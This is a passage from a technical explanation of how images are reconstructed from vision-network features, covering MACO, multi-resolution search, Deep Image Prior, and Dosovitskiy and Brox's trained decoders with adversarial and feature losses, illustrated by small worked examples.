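Fel and colleagues tested whether the images depict the intended class by giving them to six other classifiers. The classifiers assigned 48% to 84% of MACO's images for the vision transformer to the intended class, compared with 25% to 62% of the earlier method's. The researchers also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would excite a unit more. People who had seen MACO's images for that unit did significantly better than people who had seen the earlier method's images. The results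 of this second group did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen no images.

The fixed magnitudes may not account for most of this improvement. MACO also crops the image at random and adds noise at every step. For one transformer, Fel and colleagues measured how far the images lay from real photographs of the same class in the network's own features, where a lower score is better:

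| Method | With its random changes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, before a final masking step | 618 | 707 |
| Fourier coordinates | 673 | 736 |

Fixing the magnitudes alone lowers the score by 29 points. Applying random crops and noise to the image as well lowers it by another 89.

Fel and colleagues also inverted features from the second-to-last layer of a vision transformer, but they show only example pictures. They caution that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well. If a classifier relies on a pattern that is rare in photographs, revealing that pattern may require an image with an unusual spectrum, which MACO cannot produce.

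### Searching at several resolutions at once

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) favours coarse structure without using measurements from photographs. It builds the image as a sum of components with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, all enlarged to full size. A squashing function keeps the sum within the valid range of pixel values. Gradient descent updates every component at once.

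A two-pixel version has one shared component, c, and two separate components, p₁ and p₂, with x₁ = c + p₁ and x₂ = c + p₂. When the loss depends only on the second pixel, gradient descent raises c and p₂ equally, so the first pixel rises half as fast as the second. A search that starts at (1, 3) and raises the second pixel to 8 therefore ends at (3.5, 8). In a full-sized image, the 1 × 1 component receives the combined gradient of all the pixels, so changes that many pixels share add up, while noise largely cancels out. The 224 × 224 component can still represent fine detail, so the stack excludes almost no images.

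Fort and Whitaker mostly searched for images whose CLIP features matched those of a written description. Searching over pixels alone produced noise-like patterns, and adding random shifts, noise and an average over three CLIP models gave them some structure. The picture became coherent only when they also used the stack. In the picture whose spectrum they plot, energy falls as the inverse square of frequency, as it typically does in photographs. This spectrum emerged from the search, whereas MACO copies its spectrum from ImageNet.

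Fort and Whitaker also reconstructed photographs from CLIP's final features, which reduce 150,528 pixel values to 512 numbers. The examples keep the main objects, layout and colours, but details differ between two reconstructions of the same photograph. Fort and Whitaker consider this impressive for a 300-to-1 reduction, but they don't report reconstruction errors. Their general settings use three CLIP models. If these reconstructions did too, the search had 1,536 numbers to match, and the reduction was closer to 100 to 1.

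A single CLIP model was usually enough, but some CLIP models gave particularly bad images for no obvious reason. A prior that works with one encoder may therefore fail with a closely related one.

### Deep Image Prior on current encoders

Onoo and colleagues used Deep Image Prior, an untrained network, to reconstruct images from noisy features. They avoided trained generators, which could introduce biases from their training data. They applied ten levels of noise to the features and fitted the network to the noisy features at each level for 10,000 steps. They define an image's *representation size* at a layer as the largest correlation distance between the noisy and the true features at which the reconstruction still comes within 0.1 of the original.

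An untrained network also removes noise by itself, so a large value could reflect the prior instead of the encoder. A control experiment checked this by adding noise directly to the photographs and fitting the network to the noisy pixels. The table compares this control with five layers of VGG19.

| What they added noise to | Average representation size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with no encoder | 0.32 | 0.047 |
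| conv1_1 | 0.81 | 0.024 |
| conv2_1 | 0.78 | 0.046 |
| conv3_1 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| conv4_1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| conv5_1 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The first three layers tolerate far more noise than the pixels do, so the prior can't explain their results. Onoo and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, since layers with more numbers tended to have larger representation sizes. At conv4_1 the average is close to the control's and the results vary greatly between images, so they are weak evidence about the encoder. By conv5_1 a small disturbance is usually enough to prevent the image from being recovered.

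The prior makes another of their findings harder to interpret. Images of pure noise had a representation size of zero at every layer, which they link to how well VGG19 had learned to represent such images. But Ulyanov and colleagues had found that an untrained convolutional network is slow to fit noise, so the search might have failed even if the features contained everything needed to reconstruct the images. Repeating the test with a search over pixels, as Onoo and colleagues did for the photographs, would help distinguish the two explanations.

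The results for CLIP are inconsistent. Onoo and colleagues report accurate recovery from its lower layers, even with noise in the features, and from the lower to middle layers of DINOv2. But alongside example reconstructions from the larger of their two CLIP models, they describe inversion with Deep Image Prior as unstable and say it often produces an image of a single colour, across layers. They don't explain why. A blank image is unlikely to match the early features of a detailed photograph, so the search may have failed, and the blank images alone don't show that CLIP discarded the picture. Comparing the blank images' features with the target features would show whether the search had found a match.

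### Where hand-designed ends

One way to classify these priors is by whether a different collection of photographs would change them. The colour coordinates of Olah and colleagues would change, though they depend only on a small table of correlations between three channels. MACO would also change, because its magnitudes are averages over ImageNet. Those magnitudes are therefore a learned component, although Fel and colleagues describe the method as free of any parametric image prior.

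The two-pixel example shows how restrictive such a component can be. The training images were (8, 2) and (2, 8). In both, the pixels add up to 10 and differ by 6. Fixing these two magnitudes leaves only the signs free, and the only possible images with positive pixels are (8, 2) and (2, 8), the same two that the generator could produce. Real pictures have many thousands of phases, so MACO can produce a huge variety of images, and an average spectrum contains no information about particular objects. But MACO still can't reproduce a photograph whose magnitudes differ from the average, such as one of a clear sky, even if the features determine every pixel.

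Deep Image Prior and the multi-resolution stack use no measured statistics. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) groups untrained networks with older methods based on general properties such as smoothness, and separates them from priors that capture a specific collection of images. Ulyanov and colleagues likewise call their prior handcrafted, and argue that inversions made with it avoid the bias of a training set.

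A prior that avoids that bias is still not neutral, because people chose the architecture. Ulyanov and colleagues found that many architectures give acceptable results, but that the best results come from tuning the architecture to the task and possibly to the individual image. For filling large holes, they replaced the noise input with smooth gradients and removed the connections that let fine detail bypass the middle of the hourglass-shaped network. For reconstructing images from AlexNet features, they used larger filters and a different way of enlarging the image. Through such choices, people can build knowledge of what photographs look like into a network that has never been trained on one.

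They also used several architectures to reconstruct a photograph from 2% of its pixels. All the networks fitted the known pixels, but each filled in the other 98% differently.

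## A decoder trained to predict the image

In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on the ImageNet training set, so the prior was learned from photographs rather than designed by hand.

Bishop's 1995 textbook had already proposed training a second network as the inverse of the first. Mahendran and Vedaldi mentioned this option in 2014 but saw a difficulty because the inverse is usually not unique. A few months before Dosovitskiy and Brox's paper, *Visualizing Object Detection Features* applied HOGgle's learned dictionary to AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The results were blurry but kept rough shapes and colours. Dosovitskiy and Brox made a learned inverse work for every layer of AlexNet, including the class scores.

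### Why squared error produces an average

Let x be a random photograph and φ its features. Dosovitskiy and Brox train the decoder f to minimise the average of ‖x − f(φ)‖². Now take all the photographs that share one feature vector φ, and let m(φ) be their average, weighted by how likely each photograph is. For these photographs the expected error splits into two parts:

E‖x − f(φ)‖² = E‖x − m(φ)‖² + ‖m(φ) − f(φ)‖²

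The cross term disappears because the deviations from an average sum to zero. The decoder cannot change E‖x − m(φ)‖², the variance among the photographs that share the features. It can only reduce the other term, which reaches zero when f(φ) = m(φ), so the ideal output is m(φ), the expected pre-image. This removes the difficulty that Mahendran and Vedaldi saw, because the pre-images of a feature vector have only one average, however many there are.

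The training set usually contains just one photograph for each feature vector, so the decoder has to estimate the average from photographs with similar features.

The blur comes from averaging. Suppose the features show that a row of five pixels changes from black (0) to white (10), but leave four equally likely positions for the edge. The average of the four possible rows is 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, which is a gradual ramp. If the features determine the position, the average has a sharp edge. A smoothness penalty with β = 2 turns every edge into a ramp, whereas an ideal decoder blurs only the edges whose position the features don't determine. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore read the amount of blur as a sign of how invariant the features are.

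Vondrick and colleagues had seen the same kind of blur with a linear method for HOG. They assumed that images and features follow a joint Gaussian distribution, under which the most likely image for a given set of features is also the average one. HOG barely changes when an edge moves a short distance, so their method averaged over the possible edge positions and kept only coarse structure.

Blur is an imperfect sign of uncertainty. A decoder that is too small or poorly trained can also blur an image. A sharp detail may be missing from the features and come instead from a regularity that the decoder learned from the training photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi add that several separate pre-images may show what the features leave open better than an average does. For example, the ramp above could equally be the reconstruction of one soft edge.

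### The decoder and its training

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. The one for fc8 has these stages:

| Stage | Output size |
|---|---|
| Input: class scores | 1,000 |
| Three fully connected layers | 4,096 each |
| Rearrangement into a grid | 4 × 4 × 256 |
| Up-convolution 1 | 8 × 8 × 256 |
| Up-convolution 2 | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| Up-convolution 3 | 32 × 32 × 64 |
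| Up-convolution 4 | 64 × 64 × 32 |
| Up-convolution 5 | 128 × 128 × 3 |

An *up-convolution* first doubles the height and width of its input by replacing each value with a 2 × 2 block that has the value in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A convolution with 5 × 5 filters then fills in the gaps. The prior is stored in the decoder's weights, about 38 million of which are in the fully connected layers. Decoders for features from convolutional layers use three ordinary convolutions instead of the fully connected layers, because those features already form a grid.

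Most of the decoders for AlexNet output a reduced image to save time. *Inverting Convolutional Networks with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, reports that decoders with full-size output were slightly better but slower to train.

A trained decoder reconstructs an image in a single pass, which took about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported 6 seconds for their search, about 1,200 times as long. The decoder's time excludes training, which took 15 passes through ImageNet for the shallower decoders and 60 for the deeper ones. A decoder therefore saves time only when it is used to reconstruct many images from the same layer.

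The method also doesn't need the encoder's derivatives. Dosovitskiy and Brox used it on local binary patterns (LBP), which record whether each neighbouring pixel is brighter than the central one and so provide no useful gradient. Researchers still train decoders this way to study newer encoders.

### The reversed ranking on HOG

Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder for HOG had an image-space error of 0.24, compared with 0.61 for HOGgle and 0.63 for gradient descent. Its lower error is unsurprising, since only the decoder was trained to minimise this error directly.

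The other two scores are harder to explain, because gradient descent had less than half of HOGgle's error in feature space. The likely reason is that HOG normalises its edge measurements and so discards overall brightness and contrast. Matching the features more closely doesn't recover either, but errors in brightness affect every pixel.

Suppose an encoder outputs only the difference between two pixels. The original is (8, 5), so the feature is 3.

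| Reconstruction | Feature | Squared error in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0.5): correct difference, too dark | 3 | 40.5 |
| (2.5, 1.5): wrong difference, too dark | 1 | 42.5 |
| (6.5, 5.5): wrong difference, nearly the right brightness | 1 | 2.5 |

The two dark reconstructions have very different feature errors but almost the same pixel error, much as gradient descent and HOGgle do. A method that has learned how bright photographs usually are can have a far lower pixel error even if it matches the feature badly. Vondrick and colleagues had avoided this problem by scoring HOGgle with a correlation that ignores overall brightness and contrast.

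### Colour and brightness that HOG does not contain

Dosovitskiy and Brox converted the photographs to greyscale before computing HOG, SIFT and LBP features, but trained the decoders to output the colour originals. All the colour in these reconstructions therefore comes from the prior. The colours were often right, especially for sky, sea, grass and trees. In other cases, such as a picture of people, the decoder left some areas grey, and occasionally it produced a wrong colour.

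Averaging can produce all three outcomes. The colours below are given as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255. If 90% of the training patches with a certain texture are green grass (60, 140, 40) and 10% are dry grass (180, 160, 80), the average is (72, 142, 44), which is nearly the colour of green grass. This is a good guess for most lawns, but it also makes dry lawns green. If a shirt is equally likely to be red (200, 40, 40), green (40, 200, 40) or blue (40, 40, 200), the average is (93, 93, 93), which is grey.

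Grey can thus indicate an uncertain colour, as blur can indicate an uncertain position, although some objects are grey. When a dry lawn is reconstructed as green, nothing in the image shows that the colour may be wrong. The green is a *hallucination*, meaning realistic content that comes from the prior and is absent from the original.

Dosovitskiy and Brox note in their supplement that the decoders for HOG, SIFT and LBP usually agreed on the colours. None of these features contain colour, and all three decoders learned from the same photographs, so they can agree even when the colour is wrong.

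The decoder for HOG also reproduced overall brightness well, with dark regions coming out dark. HOG adds a small constant when it normalises, so a trace of the absolute brightness could survive. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this by multiplying the input image by 10 or by 0.1, and the reconstruction hardly changed. They suggest that the decoder infers brightness from three kinds of evidence:

- Noise tends to have edges of similar strength in every direction, whereas a real edge has one dominant direction.
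- Many dark-to-light edges pointing the same way suggest that the picture gets brighter in that direction.
- Recognisable content, such as sky, has a typical brightness.

They also found that the decoder had to combine information from large regions to estimate brightness. HOGgle's dictionary covers only 5 × 5 cells at a time, which may be another reason for its high pixel error.

The scaling test is also a simple distribution shift. Because the reconstruction hardly changes, the decoder wrongly gives a photograph at a tenth of its normal brightness an ordinary exposure. Similarly, HOGgle's reconstruction of a photograph of a man in a dark room showed a wall, a lamp post and a chair that a person could not see in the original. Those objects were present in the HOG features, which amplify faint edges, so the reconstruction was misleading only about how visible they were.

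### What the decoder recovers from AlexNet

AlexNet receives colour images, so the colour in a reconstruction can come from the features, the prior or both. In their 2016 paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox list the errors of the 2015 decoders beside those of Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient descent:

| Layer | Decoder, image space | Gradient descent, image space | Gradient descent, feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
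| conv5 | 35% | 71% | 19% |
| fc6 | 51% | 80% | 19% |
| fc7 | 56% | 82% | 16% |
| fc8 | 58% | 84% | 9% |

The decoder's images lose fine detail through the convolutional layers and become clearly worse at fc6, but even those from fc8 keep the colours and the rough position of large objects. Gradient descent gives sharper images, but those from the higher layers lose both colour and position. The feature-space error of gradient descent is lowest at fc8, where its image-space error is highest.

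Mahendran and Vedaldi had concluded from scrambled reconstructions that the deep layers are largely insensitive to position. The two results are compatible if position has a small but consistent effect on the features. If moving an object changes the fc8 features by 1% of their length, putting it in the wrong place adds only 0.01² = 0.0001 to the feature-matching loss, so a search can easily leave the object there. A decoder trained on pixels can learn to respond strongly to the same 1% change because that change corresponds to a large change in the image.

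Dosovitskiy and Brox tested how well the features preserve position by moving an object around a picture and inverting the features each time. Reconstructions from fc6 followed the object's position precisely, and those from fc8 followed it roughly. Reconstructions from fc7 and especially fc8 also tended to be symmetrical. Averaging would produce this symmetry if the features hardly distinguish a picture from its mirror image. In the two-pixel example, the decoder likewise mixed (8, 2) and (2, 8) into (6.2, 3.8).

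To test whether the decoder caused the blur, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained *autoencoders* with the same architecture, this time also adjusting AlexNet's weights to make its features easier to decode. The autoencoders reconstructed images almost perfectly from conv5 and much better than before from the fully connected layers, so most of the blur can't be due to the size of the layers or the depth of the decoders. Dosovitskiy and Brox interpret the gap as the information that AlexNet loses because it was trained to classify. Some of the gap may instead reflect information that survives in a form that is hard to decode, since an autoencoder's encoder and decoder adapt to each other.

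Unexpectedly, the autoencoders reconstructed images better from conv4 than from conv1, although everything that reaches conv4 has first passed through a conv1 layer with the same large steps and pooling. The deeper networks must therefore make better use of the information that conv1 passes on. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that these networks learn a better prior and can fill in details that the shallow one blurs.

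### How much of the colour comes from fc8

In the most direct test, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make a green and a blue copy, then decoded the fc8 features of all three images. Each reconstruction had the colour of its input. If the decoder had simply learned to make apples red, all three would have come out red, because their shapes are identical. The fc8 features must therefore depend on the hue. The blue apple is the most convincing case, since the decoder is unlikely to have learned blue from photographs of apples.

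But the predicted class changed with the hue. AlexNet classified the red apple as a pomegranate, the green one as a Granny Smith and the blue one as a croquet ball, each with a probability above 0.9. The decoder could have learned the typical colour of each class without using any other information about the hue.

Dosovitskiy and Brox set the five largest scores to zero, which hardly affected the reconstruction. Keeping only those five gave a much poorer result. They conclude that most of the information lies in the small probabilities of the other classes. Small probabilities can carry this information because the decoder receives the scores before they are converted to probabilities. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001 are both close to zero, but the corresponding scores differ by ln 100, or about 4.6.

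The check rules out a decoder that relies only on the winning class, but the decoder could still infer green from slightly raised scores for many other green things. The hue would then affect the features, but the decoder would still need correlations learned from ImageNet to turn the scores into a colour. The poor result from the five largest scores is also weak evidence, because a vector with 995 zeros is unlike anything the decoder saw in training. The decoder might fail on it even if the five scores contained useful information. Training a new decoder on those five scores would give a fairer comparison.

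Dosovitskiy and Brox also altered the features of other layers. When they set all the active features in fc6 to the same value, the reconstructions hardly changed, so almost everything the decoder uses there comes from which of the 4,096 features are active. Setting a random half of the features to zero did more damage, whereas removing the weakest half of the active ones did little. The decoder's output clearly depends on the features and is not just a typical ImageNet picture. These tests can't show whether the features encode a particular colour or the decoder infers it from the type of scene, because the pattern of active features could convey either the colour or the scene type.

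Decoding random features shows how much the decoder can supply without an original image. Dosovitskiy and Brox drew each feature separately from the values it takes on real photographs, then doubled the drawn values to increase the contrast. The pictures decoded from conv5 looked something like abstract art, but those from the fully connected layers were much more realistic. The same procedure with autoencoders gave far less natural pictures. None of these feature vectors came from a photograph, so a natural-looking reconstruction is not in itself evidence that the features describe such a scene.

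Experiments without a decoder give better evidence that the features contain colour. In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) gave AlexNet 1,331 images, each a single colour. When they plotted the fc7 features along the two directions in which they varied most, the colours formed something close to a colour wheel. These images contain no objects, so a link between objects and their usual colours can't explain the result. In images of a coloured square on a coloured background, the background accounted for about twice as much of the variation in fc7 as the square. The features may therefore represent an object's colour less well than the colour of its surroundings.

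They also moved a black rectangle around a white background while changing its proportions. The rectangle's position accounted for 50% of the variation after conv5 and 34% at fc7, which is consistent with fc7 being less sensitive to position but still retaining some information about it.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that colour could be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and less accurately from its fully connected layers. Some of the colour information in a trained AlexNet's features may therefore be left over from the input, so its presence doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier relies on colour.

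These results make it very likely that fc8 contains information about hue, but they don't show how much of the colour accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on it. To measure this, one could train a second decoder to predict the colour originals from the fc8 features of greyscale copies. Any colour it predicted correctly would come from the prior, and the original decoder's advantage over it would show how much the colour information in the features adds. Dosovitskiy and Brox used greyscale inputs for HOG, SIFT and LBP but report no such test for AlexNet. They also measured error on ImageNet's validation photographs, where correlations learned from the ImageNet training set are especially likely to hold.

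## Adding an adversarial loss and a feature loss

A decoder trained on squared pixel error returns a blurry average because the average has the lowest expected error. In 2016 Dosovitskiy and Brox added a few convolutional layers to the decoder and changed its training loss. The new loss compares images partly by their features and includes an *adversarial* term from a second network trained to distinguish the decoder's images from photographs.

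### The three terms

For a training photograph x with features φ, the decoder f is trained to minimise

L = λ_feat ‖C(f(φ)) − C(x)‖² − λ_adv log D(f(φ)) + λ_img ‖f(φ) − x‖²

C, the *comparator*, is a fixed network that computes features of the original image and its reconstruction. In most experiments it is AlexNet up to conv5, regardless of which layer the decoder inverts. D, the *discriminator*, outputs the probability that an image is a photograph. The last term is the old pixel loss. The weights are 0.01 for the feature loss, 100 for the adversarial loss and 0.000002 for the pixel loss. The adversarial term doesn't dominate despite its large weight, because the other two terms add up errors over many positions.

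The feature term still leads to averaging, but of conv5 features instead of pixels. In the earlier example, a row of five pixels changes from 0 to 10 at one of four equally likely positions. If the comparator outputs only the largest step between neighbouring pixels, its output is 10 wherever the edge is.

| Output | Expected squared error in pixels | Squared error in the feature | Occurs in training |
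|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 62.5 | 56.25 | No |
| 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| 0, 0, 10, 7.5, 10 | 93.75 | 0 | No |

The ramp has the lowest pixel error, but its largest step is only 2.5. A large enough weight on the feature term rules out the ramp, while a sharp edge in any of the four positions adds nothing to the feature loss. Real conv5 features also change little when an edge moves slightly, so the decoder gains less by blurring the edge.

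The last row has a sharp edge followed by a dent. Its feature is also correct, and the dent brings its pixel error below that of the clean edge. The combined feature and pixel loss would therefore be lowest for this row, even though no such row occurs in training. With real images, the equivalent of the dent is high-frequency noise, which the discriminator is used to remove.

The discriminator learns by minimising −log D(x) on photographs and −log(1 − D(f(φ))) on the decoder's images. Let p(x) be the density of photographs at an image x and q(x) the density of the decoder's images. With equal numbers of both, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so the adversarial term becomes

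−log D(x) = log(1 + q(x)/p(x))

This penalty is high for images that the decoder produces much more often than they occur among photographs. It plays the same role as the smoothness penalty R(x), but it is learned from photographs rather than set by a hand-chosen formula. It also changes during training. If the decoder's images contain checkerboard patterns, the discriminator can learn to detect them, and the penalty on them rises until they disappear.

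*Supplementary material for "Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics"* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) lists the discriminator's layers. Their filter sizes imply that the discriminator processes 121 overlapping patches, each 63 pixels wide, and averages its responses over them. It therefore supplies a mostly local prior, since it can learn what edges and textures look like but has little information about how the parts of a large object fit together.

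The pixel term mainly keeps training stable. Dosovitskiy and Brox also stopped updating the discriminator whenever its loss fell below a tenth of the decoder's adversarial loss. At test time, they need neither the discriminator nor the comparator, and they apply no penalty to the image.

### The errors of the three methods

The table gives image-space error first and feature-space error second, as percentages on a scale where a randomly drawn test image again scores 100%. The figures are the same in the first and published versions of the paper. A dash marks a value that Dosovitskiy and Brox don't report.

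| Method | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with a smoothness penalty | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| Decoder of 2015, pixel loss | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
| New decoder, pixel loss only | – | 46 / 79 | – | – |
| New decoder, all three terms | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |
| The same with VideoNet as comparator | – | 51 / 57 | – | – |

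At fc6, no method has the lowest error on both measures, and the full model has the lowest error on neither. Dosovitskiy and Brox still consider its pictures significantly better than those of both earlier methods. Its advantage is that its pictures are sharp and look natural, which neither measure captures.

The right baseline for judging the new terms is the new decoder trained with the pixel loss alone, not the 2015 decoder. The new decoder is larger, and with the pixel loss alone its image-space error is 46%, compared with 51% for the 2015 decoder. Adding the two terms raises the image-space error from 46% to 55% and lowers the feature-space error from 79% to 48%. At 79%, the blurry image is nearly as different from the original in AlexNet's features as a random photograph would be, even though it is much closer in pixels.

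The feature-space scores could favour the full model, since both its training loss and the test use AlexNet. VideoNet, which has the same architecture but was trained on video frames without labels, provides a partial check. When VideoNet replaces AlexNet in the loss, the feature-space error still falls from 79% to 57%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on training with AlexNet.

The loss of pixel accuracy is partly unavoidable. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) define realism by how closely the distribution of a method's outputs matches that of real images. They prove that, for any measure of error, the best achievable realism never improves as the permitted error shrinks. They also show that perfect realism requires at most twice the lowest possible squared error. A method that draws its output at random from the images that fit the data, each with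 the correct probability, is perfectly realistic and has exactly twice that lowest error. In the two-pixel example, the squared error was 15.12 for the average and 30.24 for the random draw.

Doubling the squared error multiplies the distance by about 1.41. If 46% were the lowest possible error at fc6, a perfectly realistic method of this kind would have an error of roughly 65%. The full model's 55% lies between the two, which is plausible for pictures that look fairly natural but still have visible faults. Blau and Michaeli saw a similar transition when they trained a network to remove noise from pictures of digits. As they increased the weight of the adversarial loss, the results went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

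The theorem doesn't make the feature-space error unavoidable. A method that drew from all the photographs with exactly the given features, including the original, would have 0% error in feature space without any loss of realism. The full model's 48% therefore reflects the limits of the decoder and its training.

### Sharp pictures of the wrong objects

Dosovitskiy and Brox retrained the fc6 decoder with different terms removed and compared the pictures by eye:

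| Terms in the loss | Reconstructions from fc6 |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Blurry |
| Pixels and discriminator | Sharp, but without the objects in the original |
| Pixels and features | Very noisy |
| Features and discriminator | Similar to the full model, with artefacts at the border |
| All three | The best overall |

The decoder trained with a pixel loss and a discriminator is the most informative case. Any natural-looking image that roughly matches the blurry picture satisfies both loss terms, so adding the discriminator does not necessarily sharpen that picture into the original.

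The two-pixel example shows why. When the feature is 8, the original is (8, 2) in 70% of cases and (2, 8) in the rest, and the average is (6.2, 3.8). Suppose the training set also contains the image (6, 4), whose feature is 6, and that the discriminator gives every training image the same score. The expected pixel error is 15.2 for (6, 4) and 21.6 for (8, 2), so (6, 4) has the lower combined pixel and adversarial loss. It is realistic and close to the average, but it is not a pre-image. Its squared feature error is 4, so adding a feature term with a weight above 1.6 makes (8, 2) the better choice.

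In principle, a discriminator could catch this mistake if it also received the features. According to the first version of Dosovitskiy and Brox's paper, theirs did. If they used the same discriminator in the ablation, it had not learned to check well enough whether a picture matched its features. They give no error figures for the pictures with the wrong objects. The feature-space error would show how far these were from being pre-images.

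The feature loss preserves only the details that the comparator captures. The discriminator can make other details look natural but can't make them correct. In a separate experiment, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained small autoencoders with different comparators. With AlexNet, fine details such as flower petals and the sails of a ship came out wrong, perhaps because its first layer moves across the image in steps of four pixels. A comparator trained to ignore colour changes gave inexact colours. The autoencoder's pixel error was 21.5% with AlexNet and 15.3% with a plain squared-error loss, although the AlexNet version kept more texture.

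Realism also depends on which images the discriminator learned from. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, demonstrated this on brain scans. They trained networks to convert one type of MRI scan into another, and varied the share of target scans with tumours from 0% to 100%. Three kinds of network gave different results:

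- **CycleGAN**, which learns from unpaired scans with an adversarial loss, added tumours to healthy brains or removed real ones, depending on that share.
- **A conditional GAN**, which learns from matched pairs and whose discriminator also sees the input scan, changed the diagnosis less often. In the examples, tumours still grew as their share in training rose.
- **A network trained on absolute pixel error alone** was the most consistent, but it failed on tumours when the training set contained none.

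The conditional GAN is the closest of these to Dosovitskiy and Brox's model, though it has no feature loss. Its milder errors suggest that paired training removes much, but not all, of the problem.

Dosovitskiy and Brox checked whether their decoder merely retrieves training photographs. For several test images, they found the closest training images by comparing both pixels and the features of each AlexNet layer. One test image had a near-duplicate in the training set, but in most cases the reconstruction matched the original better than the retrieved photographs did, especially for varied classes such as dogs. The decoder therefore combines what it learned from many photographs, though it may still hallucinate details.

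### Encoding the reconstruction again

In another test, Dosovitskiy and Brox computed the features of a reconstruction, decoded them, and repeated the cycle up to 20 times. The full model's pictures started to change significantly only after four to eight rounds, while those from the decoder trained on pixels alone quickly drifted from the original.

The two-pixel decoder drifts for the same reason. It turns a feature of 8 into an image whose feature is 6.2. If the training images for other feature values have the same proportions, each round multiplies the feature by 0.775, and after four rounds it has fallen to 2.9. A decoder that returns (8, 2) doesn't drift, because the feature of that image is still 8.

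That second decoder is still wrong whenever the original was (2, 8). Stability under re-encoding suggests that a reconstruction keeps the features the decoder uses, but the reconstruction may still not resemble the original. For example, a decoder that replaced every terrier with the same standard terrier could pass the test no matter how many times it was repeated.

The result also doesn't show that all the features match. At fc6, the features of the first reconstruction are off by 48%, yet the next reconstruction looks much the same, so much of that difference must lie in directions that barely affect the decoder's output.

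### One picture for each feature vector

A single reconstruction can't show which of its details the features determine. Dosovitskiy and Brox wanted to draw many different images for the same feature vector, but they report that giving the decoder random noise as a second input doesn't achieve this, even when the discriminator also receives the features. The training set has only one photograph per feature vector, and nothing in the loss forces the decoder to produce different images for the same vector.

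The pixel term even works against variety. Let x̂ be the random output for the features φ and x̄ its average. If the noise is independent of the original, the expected pixel error gains a third part, in addition to the two derived for the 2015 decoder:

E‖x̂ − x̄‖²

This is the variance of the outputs, which is zero when the decoder ignores the noise. The feature term also penalizes any variation that the comparator detects. Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter (2022), in *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems*, prove that the variance also shrinks to zero when the squared error applies to the average of several outputs, which other researchers had proposed to increase variety.

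The adversarial term also removes the blur and grey areas that suggested which details the features don't determine. A sharp edge looks the same whether the features determine its position or the decoder picked one of four possible positions. Bendel and colleagues give the example of a medical scan, where a doctor may need the probability that a disease is present, which a single convincing image can't provide.

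Later methods change the training to encourage varied outputs. Bendel and colleagues describe a discriminator by Adler and Öktem that takes two images at once, either one real and one generated or both generated, which makes identical outputs easy to detect. This prevented complete collapse in their tests but still left too little variety. Bendel and colleagues instead reward the standard deviation of the outputs and apply an absolute-error loss to the outputs' average. With the right weight, this provably gives the correct mean and covariance when the pixels are independent and normally distributed. Real pixels aren't, so in practice they tune the weight on data. *Deep unfolding of MCMC kernels* (2026) still describes collapse as typical of purely adversarial training and uses the same reward.

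For AlexNet, *Visualizing Object Detection Features* had already produced several inversions per feature vector with its learned dictionary, but the differences were often subtle, such as slightly shifted edges. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, found a more general solution:

1. Train an autoencoder that compresses each photograph into a short code, using the same combination of feature and discriminator losses.
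2. Train an invertible network that, given the AlexNet features φ, turns this code into a vector v with normally distributed values.
3. To sample, draw a random v, run the invertible network backwards with the same φ, and decode the resulting code.

The invertible network learns by maximising the probability of the training codes given their features. If it assigned probability to only one code per feature vector, the differing codes of photographs with similar features would have almost no probability, and the loss would be very high. Training needs only one photograph per feature vector because the network generalises across similar features.

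Rombach and colleagues compared the realism of their samples with that of Dosovitskiy and Brox's model on pictures of animals, using a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The two models were almost equal at fc6, but at fc8 Rombach and colleagues' model scored 26.4 and Dosovitskiy and Brox's scored 36.1. The fc6 scores were 24.3 and 24.9, respectively. The comparison doesn't test whether the samples have the given features.

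Comparing several samples reconstructed from the same features shows which details vary and which stay constant. When Rombach and colleagues inverted FaceNet, a face-recognition network, pose varied more between samples from deeper layers, while glasses remained visible at every layer they tested. They conclude that FaceNet treats glasses as part of a person's identity. Editing the glasses in a face also changed FaceNet's output strongly, which supports this conclusion. Without such a check, a detail that stays constant across samples could also come from the prior, if nearly all training images with similar features share it.

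## Using one network's generator to visualise other networks

Dosovitskiy and Brox published their trained decoders, so other researchers could use them as ready-made priors. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used the fc6 decoder for activation maximisation, the search for an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron. The neuron could belong to AlexNet or another network.

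Activation maximisation depends more on the prior than feature inversion does, because it optimises a single neuron's activation, whereas inverting an fc6 feature vector means matching 4,096 values. It also has no original image to compare the result with, so errors caused by the prior cannot be measured in image space.

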